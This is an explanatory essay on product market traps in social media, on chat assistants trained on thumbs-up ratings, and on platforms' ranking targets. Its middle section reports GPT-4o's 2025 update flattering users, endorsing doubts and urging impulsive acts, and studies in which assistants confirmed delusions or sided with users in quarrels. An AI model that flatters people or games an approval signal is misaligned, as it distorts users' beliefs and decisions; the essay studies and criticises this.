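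Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) write in *Product market traps in social media* that the average student would pay to eliminate both TikTok and Instagram, but the evidence is firm only for TikTok. Students' answers about Instagram varied so much that the average valuation of −$6 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the median user wanted to be paid about $10 to accept everyone leaving. For both platforms, though, students clearly valued keeping their accounts much less when the alternative was for everyone to leave.

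### Why every student joins

The TikTok averages give the following payoffs for a typical user, where zero is her position if nobody at her university uses TikTok. Using it when everyone else does is worth −24 to her. Leaving by herself would lower her payoff by another 55, to −79. Using TikTok after everyone else has left is worth 39.

| | Others use TikTok | Others don't |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | **−24** | **39** |
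| She doesn't | −79 | 0 |

A student is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, by 55 if they use it and by 39 if they don't. The same is true of every student, so they all join and end up at −24, although they would all be at zero if none had joined. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Few real students will match all these averages. But the researchers also surveyed 336 students who didn't use TikTok, and on average they would pay $65 to have the students on TikTok leave it. That is fairly close to the 79 in the table for the cost to a user of being left out.

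Each student in the table knows all four payoffs and picks the better option every time. Unlike the user in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, she has no impulsive self. She is worse off because of what other people choose, not because she makes a mistake.

Students are therefore harmed even if wellbeing consists only of getting what one actually prefers. An economist who follows Samuelson can infer from a student's choice that she prefers −24 to −79, but can't infer how she ranks −24 against zero, because no student can bring about zero by herself. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product but would prefer that it didn't exist.

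A company could also increase demand for its product by making life worse for people who don't use it. Suppose TikTok makes a change that lowers the payoff of being left out from −$79 to −$99. The payment a user would need to leave on her own rises from $55 to $75. An economist who measures benefit by that payment would record a $20 gain, although using TikTok is still worth −$24 to her. Bursztyn and colleagues mention two possible examples of such changes, which are that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and X hides full threads.

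### Would an agreement to leave hold?

If all the students in the payoff table promised to leave, the promise would soon break down, because anyone who went back would gain 39. About 70% of real users on each platform wanted payment to leave even when the others had been asked to leave too. An agreement might be enough for the other 30% or so, who did not want payment.

Australia has tried something close to getting everyone to leave at once. In December 2025 it banned people under 16 from holding accounts on ten large platforms. The law fines companies but doesn't punish teenagers. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues surveyed Australian teenagers about four months later and estimated that only 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying (*Why Bans Fail*, 2026). Those still using the platforms often said that their friends were there or that they feared missing out. On average, the teenagers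 said that 68% of their peers would have to stop before they did. Two months after the first survey, compliance had fallen to about 5%, according to the revised version of the paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026).

The 68% figure suggests that many of these teenagers are not in a strict prisoner's dilemma. They say they would rather stay off once enough others had left, so their problem is getting enough people to leave. If they are right about themselves, a ban that most people obeyed at first might last, while one that most people ignored would fade. But nobody has observed how they would behave if two thirds of their friends left.

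Students might also leave one platform together and then gather on another. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* reports an experiment, run when the US seemed likely to ban TikTok, in which other social apps gained more value from a collective ban than from one person's departure. If the new app created the same pressure to join, the students would be no better off.

### Watches, handbags and parties

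Economists have long described similar traps with goods that people buy for status. Suppose two colleagues each value outranking the other at $3,000 and would pay $3,000 to avoid being outranked. A watch that raises its owner's rank costs $1,000. If only one of them buys it, the buyer gains $2,000 and the other loses $3,000. If both buy it, their ranks stay equal and each is $1,000 poorer. Each is better off buying whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither bought one.

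Bursztyn and colleagues asked 500 Americans about luxury brands such as Gucci and Rolex. Of those who had bought from one, 44% would prefer a world without any of these brands, as would 69% of those who hadn't. They also found that 91% of iPhone owners would prefer Apple to release a new model every two years instead of every year, but only 8% would prefer a world without iPhones.

These answers fit the idea of a status race, but they are weaker evidence than the TikTok experiment because no money was involved. The luxury question covered all the brands at once, so a woman who loves her Rolex could still wish that none of the brands existed because she dislikes the others. People may also want fewer iPhones for environmental reasons.

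Social media can create status races through likes and followers. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a model by the economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton. A few people join early because they gain visibility, and others follow because they would lose too much socially by staying away. The economists compare this to a party that people don't want to attend but feel obliged to go to once others are going. In their model, fiercer competition for status makes the network larger but its members worse off, so a platform that maximises its number of users has a reason to encourage that competition.

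According to Donaldson, Instagram tested hiding public like counts between 2019 and 2021, and users felt less lonely and had fewer negative feelings. Instagram then made hiding them optional. An optional setting may achieve little in a status race, because when one person opts out, the others go on competing.

### Who took part

The researchers recruited only students, and about 72% of the users in their samples were women. Participants also had to be willing to share their account names and consider leaving the platform, which ruled out 43% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, so the preference is common among students who use Instagram but may not be the majority view.

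Other Americans may value the platforms more. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a representative sample of US internet users and found that Instagram users wanted $91 on average to leave by themselves for a month, almost twice what the students wanted. It didn't ask how much they would want if everyone left together. The students wanted $53 less on average in that case. If the same were true of the wider population, Instagram would still be worth $38 a month to its average user.

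Bursztyn also has a commercial interest in the subject. He founded and runs NOMO, a company that encourages people to take breaks from social media together.

### A departure that never happened

No university came close to the two-thirds threshold, so the researchers never carried out a collective deactivation. On average, only 7% of each university's undergraduates belonged to the panel used for recruitment. The researchers admit that their wording "may come close to the boundary of deception", but say they saw no other practical way to give the answers real stakes.

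The method works only if students believed the departure might happen. In the Instagram survey, they put the chance at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less willing to pay for it. This is reassuring, but each student knew that the researchers would let only one person decide. A student who wanted to express disapproval of TikTok could turn down $100 on the survey without much risk of losing it.

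The answers about maps suggest that some students did express disapproval, or something like it. The average price for giving up maps fell from $49 to $17 when everyone would lose them, even though few people use Google Maps to keep up with friends. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may dislike big technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. If the same attitudes lowered the TikTok and Instagram figures by $32 each, correcting for this would raise them from −$24 and −$6 to about $8 and $26, which would mean that users, on average, want both platforms to exist.

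This correction is crude, because attitudes to maps may differ from attitudes to social media, and being surrounded by people on their phones can make a student's life worse. Still, the fall was $21 larger for Instagram than for maps, which is good evidence that other people's use matters. It is less certain that the average student would be better off without either platform.

Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Some may want a month's break from it but not to lose it for good. The pattern is reversed for Instagram, where 46% would pay for everyone to leave for four weeks and 57% would prefer a world without it.

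### Does wishing a product away measure wellbeing?

Suppose two students each turn down $40 so that everyone will leave TikTok. One is tired of spending her evenings keeping up with her friends' jokes. The other hardly notices TikTok but believes it is bad for children. The experiment records the same loss of welfare for both. Overvold's version of the desire theory doesn't count the stranger's cure towards your wellbeing. It does count the first student's wish to keep up with her friends without giving up her evenings, but not the second student's wish for children to be safe.

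The students' own explanations suggest that both social pressure and habit are involved. The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok, but 33% of those on TikTok mentioned addiction. Impulsive use alone doesn't easily explain the main result, because a student whose only problem was self-control could have accepted a small payment to leave the platform alone.

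A hedonist would want to know how the students would feel, which the experiment didn't measure. The table puts a student who leaves by herself at −79, yet people who left Facebook while their friends stayed felt slightly better on average. Students on TikTok may differ from Facebook users, but they may also overestimate how much they would mind being left out, as the assistant professors did with being refused tenure. When the researchers asked users who would prefer a world without TikTok how they would feel as the only one to leave, 33% expected not to mind much and 17% expected to benefit. If the others would also mind less than they fear, they may not need to wait for everyone else to leave.

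## Chat assistants trained on their users' approval

Social media companies mostly infer what people want from their behaviour. Developers of chat assistants can also ask them, and ChatGPT and Claude let people rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are stated preferences, like the opinions Twitter's users gave about individual posts, and people often give them before acting on the advice. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT using a new training signal based on such ratings, then withdrew the update within days because the assistant had begun to flatter people.

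### The GPT-4o update

A chat assistant starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns such a model into an assistant. The company first trains the model on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a request, OpenAI's system scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the assistant behaves.

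On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. As well as complimenting users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

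Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the expert testers' concerns and released the update.

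The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. OpenAI judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the assistant. If people approve of flattery in the ratings used for training, they will probably approve of it in a trial too. Checking whether ratings are a safe target requires a different kind of measure.

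By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

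Neither account gives figures, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings rather than from the other changes. OpenAI says only that user feedback probably made the flattery worse.

### How choosing the best-rated answers can do harm

A simple model shows when training on approval would help people and when it would harm them. Suppose the rating of an answer is B + F, where B is how much the answer benefits the user and F is how much it flatters them. The answer changes the user's wellbeing by B − cF, where c is the harm from each unit of flattery. B and F are independent and follow bell curves with an average of zero. Their variances, b and f, measure how much answers differ in benefit and in flattery.

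If an answer has a rating of r, some of that is probably benefit and some flattery. The best estimate divides r between them in proportion to their variances:

expected benefit = rb/(b + f)

expected flattery = rf/(b + f)

Subtracting c times the flattery from the benefit gives:

expected change in wellbeing = r(b − cf)/(b + f)

High ratings are therefore a good sign if b is greater than cf, and a bad sign if b is smaller. If b = 1 and c = 0.5, a unit of flattery does half as much harm as a unit of benefit does good. The expected change is then +0.25r when answers differ equally in benefit and flattery (f = 1), and −0.2r when they differ much more in flattery (f = 4). When f = 2, we can't tell from the rating whether an answer will help.

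Suppose a developer generates several answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest rating. Reinforcement learning is more complicated, but it also favours highly rated answers. The table shows the average result.

| Answers to choose from | Rating of the winner, f = 1 | Change in wellbeing, f = 1 | Rating of the winner, f = 4 | Change in wellbeing, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
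| 2 | 0.80 | **+0.20** | 1.26 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 2.18 | **+0.54** | 3.44 | −0.69 |
| 100 | 3.55 | **+0.89** | 5.61 | −1.12 |

More selection strengthens a process's effect, whether helpful or harmful. The harmful process also gets higher ratings than the helpful one in every row, because its flattery varies more and so gives the developer more extreme answers to pick from. A company that chose between the two assistants by their ratings would therefore release the harmful one.

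Predicting ratings more accurately would not solve this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a second model to predict people's preferences and use its predictions as the reward. The paper finds that training can amplify sycophancy even if unlimited data makes those predictions perfect, because the preferences themselves favour it. It also derives a correction to the reward that would counteract this, but the case for it is so far only theoretical.

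### When a proxy fails only at the extremes

In the bell-curve model, a developer could discover the problem before doing much harm. Ratings and wellbeing are related in the same way for ordinary answers as for extreme ones, so a study of ordinary answers would show whether selecting the best-rated ones is safe. With real answers, the relationship may be different at the extremes.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses a version called extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy works well on typical cases but fails on the unusual ones that strong optimisation finds. Weak optimisation may not reveal these failures.

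Suppose b and f are both 1 and c is 0.5, as in the helpful case above, except that one answer in a thousand tells the user he is a misunderstood genius. These rare answers have a flattery score of 10. A developer who picks the best-rated of ten answers will almost never see one, and users gain 0.49 on average. With a thousand answers to choose from, there is a 63% chance that at least one is of this kind, and it will nearly always be rated best. Users then lose about 2.6 on average. A developer who studied 200 answers beforehand would have an 82% chance of finding none of this kind.

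*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect of optimising a measure depends heavily on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. If the gap follows a bell curve, the measure becomes a worse guide only slowly as it rises. If the gap has heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than on a bell curve, pushing the measure higher can eventually reduce the goal, in some cases without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes weak Goodhart, where further optimisation becomes useless, from strong Goodhart, where it becomes harmful.

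It also matters whether the gap between the measure and the goal is related to the goal itself. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which the gap tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, so maximising the measure drives the goal to its minimum. Flattery may well behave like this, because an honest answer and a flattering one will be much the same if a man asks about a sensible plan but very different if his plan is terrible, which is also when flattery could harm him most.

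### What Claude's users approved of

The model doesn't show whether people really prefer answers that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. AI models read and summarised the conversations so that the researchers didn't see individual users' messages.

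They measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Such a conversation may leave a user believing something false, making moral judgements that don't reflect her values, or acting against them. For example, if she asks whether her boyfriend is manipulative, Claude might say yes on thin evidence, tell her to put protecting herself before saving the relationship, or write a break-up message that she sends unchanged.

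A smaller model first removed conversations with almost no such risk, like purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of distortion. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

To find out what users thought, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares ratings for conversations that had moderate or severe potential for distortion with the average for all rated conversations. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in its summary of the study.

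| What the conversation might distort | Example of a severe case | How often severe cases occurred | Approval | Approval where the distortion seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that the user has uncovered a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Values | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
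| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but at the rate for beliefs, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with fewer than 1% of those on software development.

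Users usually took an active part. They asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, what they should do and what to write, and they seldom objected to the answers. In the worst cases involving beliefs, a user described a suspicion, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the user returned with a more elaborate version. Some people ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result.

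Some of the drop in approval among people who had acted follows from how the researchers identified these cases, which makes it weaker evidence that people changed their minds once they saw the consequences. The signs that a conversation had distorted someone's actions often included expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Someone who sent Claude's message and was delighted with the result might not have been counted as a case. The high ratings from people who adopted false beliefs have the same weakness, because the signs there included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". The contrast between the two groups still shows that regret can correct a rating only if the person notices that something has gone wrong.

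The researchers also couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. People who share their hopes and troubles with an assistant may rate it generously whatever it says. So although approval was correlated with the risk of distortion, the study doesn't show that distortion caused the approval.

Another experiment suggests that developers can avoid some of the problem. Sharma and colleagues invented 360 conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. They picked the best answers using a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people would prefer, in this case helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting more strongly for answers the model rated highly barely changed how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgement. This preference model was evidently safer than raw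 thumbs-up data would suggest, but it didn't discourage such answers.

### Flattering people in a quarrel

Randomised experiments can show whether flattery itself wins approval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) began by measuring how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The study also gave them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one case in which somebody had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

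Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined they had written one of four such posts and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with an assistant that the researchers had instructed either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows the effect of getting the flattering version instead of the critical one.

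| Outcome, in points out of 7 | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, human or AI adviser (801 people) | Real quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much they felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the quarrel | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

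Willingness to repair the quarrel meant being ready to apologise, do something to improve matters or change one's own behaviour. When people wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. This may be partly because the flattering answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

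In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the answers, though an AI model had written all of them. People rated the supposedly human answers more highly, but flattery affected their judgement just as much when they thought it came from an AI. Labelling answers as machine-written would therefore probably do little to protect them. A friendlier or more mechanical tone also made no difference to their judgement.

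These results are good evidence that people rate flattering answers above critical ones, but they don't show how the effects of either compare with those of a balanced answer. In the experiment with real quarrels, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed the critical assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference could come from people feeling guilty after the criticism, rather than self-righteous after the flattery. The researchers considered including a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral answers as agreement.

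The instructions were also the same no matter who was at fault. In the imagined quarrels, the forum had already judged the writer to be in the wrong, so there was reason to think an apology was due, but nobody had judged the real quarrels. A woman who had politely refused to lend money to an unreliable cousin might have been right not to apologise, and the critical assistant could have talked her into apologising.

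The experiments also did not measure wellbeing. People reported their intentions straight after the conversation, and Cheng and colleagues did not check whether the participants made up with anyone. Losing a friend over a quarrel is bad for a person on most objective lists and often makes them unhappy, so flattery probably harms some people. The experiments show that flattery raises ratings, but they do not give a value for c in the model.

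### Four weeks with a chatbot

In a longer study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss a set personal topic each day, a set impersonal one or anything they liked.

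In Fang and colleagues' month-long study, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjusting for how they were at the start. But the researchers didn't randomise how much people used it. Someone whose flatmate moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more.

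The assigned topics and voices had small effects. People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who could talk about anything, but they were slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned either voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people assigned text. These comparisons hold daily use constant, which makes them less reliable, because the voices affected how long people talked. Making the assistant more emotionally engaging increased daily use of ChatGPT by about 40%, from 4.4 minutes with text to 6.2 minutes with the expressive voice.

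Average loneliness among all participants fell very slightly over the month. Everyone used a chatbot, so the fall may have had nothing to do with chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long study with a control group. People felt less lonely straight after each daily chatbot session, and on most days they were less lonely than the control group. A conversation can lift someone's mood for an hour without improving the rest of their life, just as a flattering answer can please them before they act on it. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained use, neither of which found lasting benefits to wellbeing.

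None of these trials varied how much the assistant flattered people, so they can't show whether training on approval ratings makes people lonelier. They suggest that neither minutes of use nor people's feelings straight after a conversation are a reliable guide to loneliness, so a developer who wants to reduce it should measure it weeks later.

### Why developers still use ratings

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI still defended user feedback, pointing out that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. The assistant may have misread the question, invented a recipe that doesn't work or written three pages when the user wanted a sentence, and often only the user knows. In the model, discarding the ratings when f = 1 would give up a real improvement.

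Ignoring ratings also gives someone else more authority. If a user says an answer helped and a developer decides it didn't, the developer needs a reason to think they know better. Sharma and colleagues regard values as something each person has to discover, and warn that even a well-meaning assistant can disempower people by replacing their judgement with its own. They also accept that people may want to defer. A man who asks Claude to write to his landlord may have thought hard about what he wants and only need help because he is bad at writing letters.

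Measures other than user approval are slower to collect and scarcer. A company can collect thumbs-up ratings from ordinary use, but to learn whether advice about a marriage was good, it would have to contact people months later and hope that they replied. Even then, they might not know how the marriage would have gone without the advice.

Delayed ratings could still help a great deal if the appeal of flattery wears off. Suppose that after a month, flattery counts for only a quarter as much in the rating as it did at first. With b = 1, c = 0.5 and f = 4, the expected change in wellbeing per point of the rating rises from −0.2 to +0.4. This is a reason to favour OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Delayed ratings would work less well for people whose beliefs the assistant has distorted, since many of them keep those beliefs and would probably approve just as warmly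 a month later.

### Standards for a good assistant

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that developers should stop treating a user's preferences as the target. They accept that learning from preferences can work for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people usually know how they want to trade cost against comfort. It is harder for a general assistant that helps someone for years, because the person's preferences will change, sometimes because of the assistant. Appealing to idealised preferences helps when people change because they have learned something, but it doesn't settle which preferences should count when someone has become a different sort of person or has adapted to bad circumstances.

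Their alternative is to train each system to meet standards suited to its role, as we expect of a doctor or a teacher. A good general assistant admits that it may not know what the user wants. If two options are hard to compare, such as two very different careers, it helps the user make an informed choice instead of declaring one best. It gives weight to the user's deeper values as well as the immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to calm somebody who wants revenge, and refuse to help if they persist.

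Tan and colleagues point out that developers already do some of this. They often pay people to judge whether answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, which means applying a standard rather than reporting a personal preference. Thumbs-up ratings from users are different, since a man who has just been told he was right to shout at his brother probably isn't asking himself whether a good adviser would have said so.

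Role-based standards fit the quarrel experiments well. A good assistant would ask the user how the brother saw the argument, even if the question was unwelcome, and let the user decide whether to apologise. The developer wouldn't have to decide what a good life is, but would need a view of what good advice is, and people disagree about that too. Some want an adviser to tell them plainly that they should leave a partner, and others would find that intrusive. Tan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards, but companies have written their own.

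A written standard also achieves little if nobody tests whether the assistant meets it. OpenAI's rules for its models, called the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. In May 2025, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good.

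The tests are also proxies. When Sharma and colleagues checked the program that judged whether an answer took over the user's decision, they found cases where it classified identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". If developers trained an assistant to score well on such a program's test, the assistant might learn to add the phrase and still make people's decisions for them.

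By 2026, Anthropic was reporting that sycophancy had declined from one generation of its models to the next. Sharma and colleagues had published their rating instructions so that other companies could measure the same risks. But Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, and the study by Sharma and colleagues didn't follow users from one conversation to the next. If a woman gives Claude a thumbs-up for a message to her sister, sends it and then loses touch with her sister, Anthropic will learn only that she liked the message, unless she comes back and mentions what happened.

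## Platforms that replaced clicks with other targets

Social media companies were looking for better targets than clicks long before anyone trained chat assistants on approval ratings. The best-documented attempt is Facebook's change in January 2018, because journalists later obtained the company's internal memos about it.

### Facebook's points for interaction

According to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), on 11 January Facebook began changing how it ranked posts in News Feed, its main page, to favour posts from friends and family over viral videos and news articles. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively watching and reading was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

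*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually leave. This gave Facebook a second, less public motive for adopting its new target, a points-based count of what it called meaningful social interactions.

| What a user does | Points |
|---|---|
| Likes a post | 1 |
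| Reacts with an emoji, reshares without adding text, or replies to an invitation | 5 |
| Writes a significant comment, message or reshare, or accepts an invitation | 30 |

It then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Nieman Lab (2021) noted that the five-point emojis included "angry" as well as "love".

Posts that started arguments could earn a lot of points. The publisher BuzzFeed posted a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, they were worth 480,000 points, as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that the publisher's posts about animals and self-care could not compete. He had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's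 researchers heard similar complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the ranking change.

Facebook's data scientists put much of the blame on reshares, where they found misinformation, abuse and violence were unusually common. The ranking favoured posts that people further down a chain of reshares, with no connection to the original author, were likely to comment on and share.

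### Less time, but no measurable gain in wellbeing

Facebook announced at the end of January 2018 that people were spending 50 million fewer hours a day on the site, a fall of about 5%. Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, linked the fall to that month's ranking change. But WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time On Facebook, And Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) dates the fall to the last quarter of 2017, after earlier changes, including some to video recommendations. The January change also reduced time spent, according to Hagey and Horwitz. It slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users.

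People found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but many users Facebook surveyed in the summer of 2018 thought their feeds had got worse. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people that year and found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. If the two groups were of equal size, a survey that large would usually detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations.

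But the survey couldn't rule out harm from the angrier posts. Once publishers and parties had changed what they wrote, people on the old ranking could see those posts too, so comparing the two groups would miss any harm common to both.

Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, defended the ranking by saying that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company employed a team to catch them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair reason not to blame one formula for everything. In Spain, for example, insults and threats on political Facebook pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence. Older divisions don't explain, however, the changes that parties said they had made to their posts to suit the formula.

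In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the boost for predicted reshares further down the chain, but only on political and health posts. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test a staff proposal to go further, but not to launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook had adopted that measure to improve wellbeing, and was now protecting it against changes meant to make the feed less harmful. In 2021, after surveying users, the company began to put less weight on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, a change CJR's *Facebook plans to show users even less political news* (2021) also describes.

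### Posts that users thought were bad for the world

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The posts that reached the most people were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these ratings and moved posts it predicted users would rate bad further down the feed. *The New York Times* reported in *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that people then saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often. According to Gizmodo, the company launched a milder version that had less effect on visits and time spent.

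Facebook did not necessarily put profit ahead of its users, because fewer visits can also mean that people valued the feed less, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. Users may have found the demoted posts entertaining while believing that the posts did harm. In that case the milder version gave users more of what they wanted but left other people worse off.

### YouTube's move to watch time and then to stars

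In 2011, YouTube's recommendations relied heavily on clicks. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on one promising thumbnail after another but keeps finding people talking about the match in their bedrooms. Each click looked like a success. When YouTube added watch time in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, but Cunningham and colleagues note that YouTube reported more people coming back in the long run.

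Watch time has its own problems. The engineer who wrote YouTube's account knew this from staying up late watching random videos. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". If someone watches for an hour and gives four or five stars to videos lasting 25 minutes in total, the valued watchtime is 25 minutes.

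YouTube now says its two goals are to help people find videos they want to watch and to maximise long-term viewer satisfaction. In Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*, a YouTube presenter says the company maximises satisfaction "so viewers keep coming back". YouTube doesn't publish the weight it gives to star ratings, so outsiders can't tell how far they override watch time.

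### How a survey answer enters a ranking

Very few users answer a survey about any given video, so a platform has to predict what the rest would have said. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company does this for Facebook's short videos. Each day Meta asks a random sample of users how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, from 1 to 5. It adjusts for the kinds of people who tend not to answer, and reduces each answer to a yes or no. It trains a small model to predict these answers from information the ranking system already has, such as the chance that the user will like or share the video. Meta adds the prediction as another term in the formula that orders the feed.

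Suppose a platform asks whether a post was worth the user's time, and calculates:

score = (chance of a like) + 30 × (chance of a comment) + w × (chance of "worth my time")

The weights for likes and comments come from Facebook's 2018 points, and w is the weight on the survey. The chances are invented.

| Post | Like | Comment | "Worth my time" | Score, w = 0 | Score, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
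| Political insult | 5% | 4% | 20% | **1.25** | 1.65 |
| Friend's baby photograph | 30% | 2% | 70% | 0.90 | **2.30** |
| Guide to mending a tap | 10% | 0.5% | 80% | 0.25 | 1.85 |

Without the survey, the insult comes first. With w at 2, the photograph comes first and the insult last. With w at 0.5, the order is the same as without the survey, so a company can truthfully say that it uses surveys even when they make little difference to the ranking. The guide, which people are most likely to find worthwhile, comes first only if w is above 6.5.

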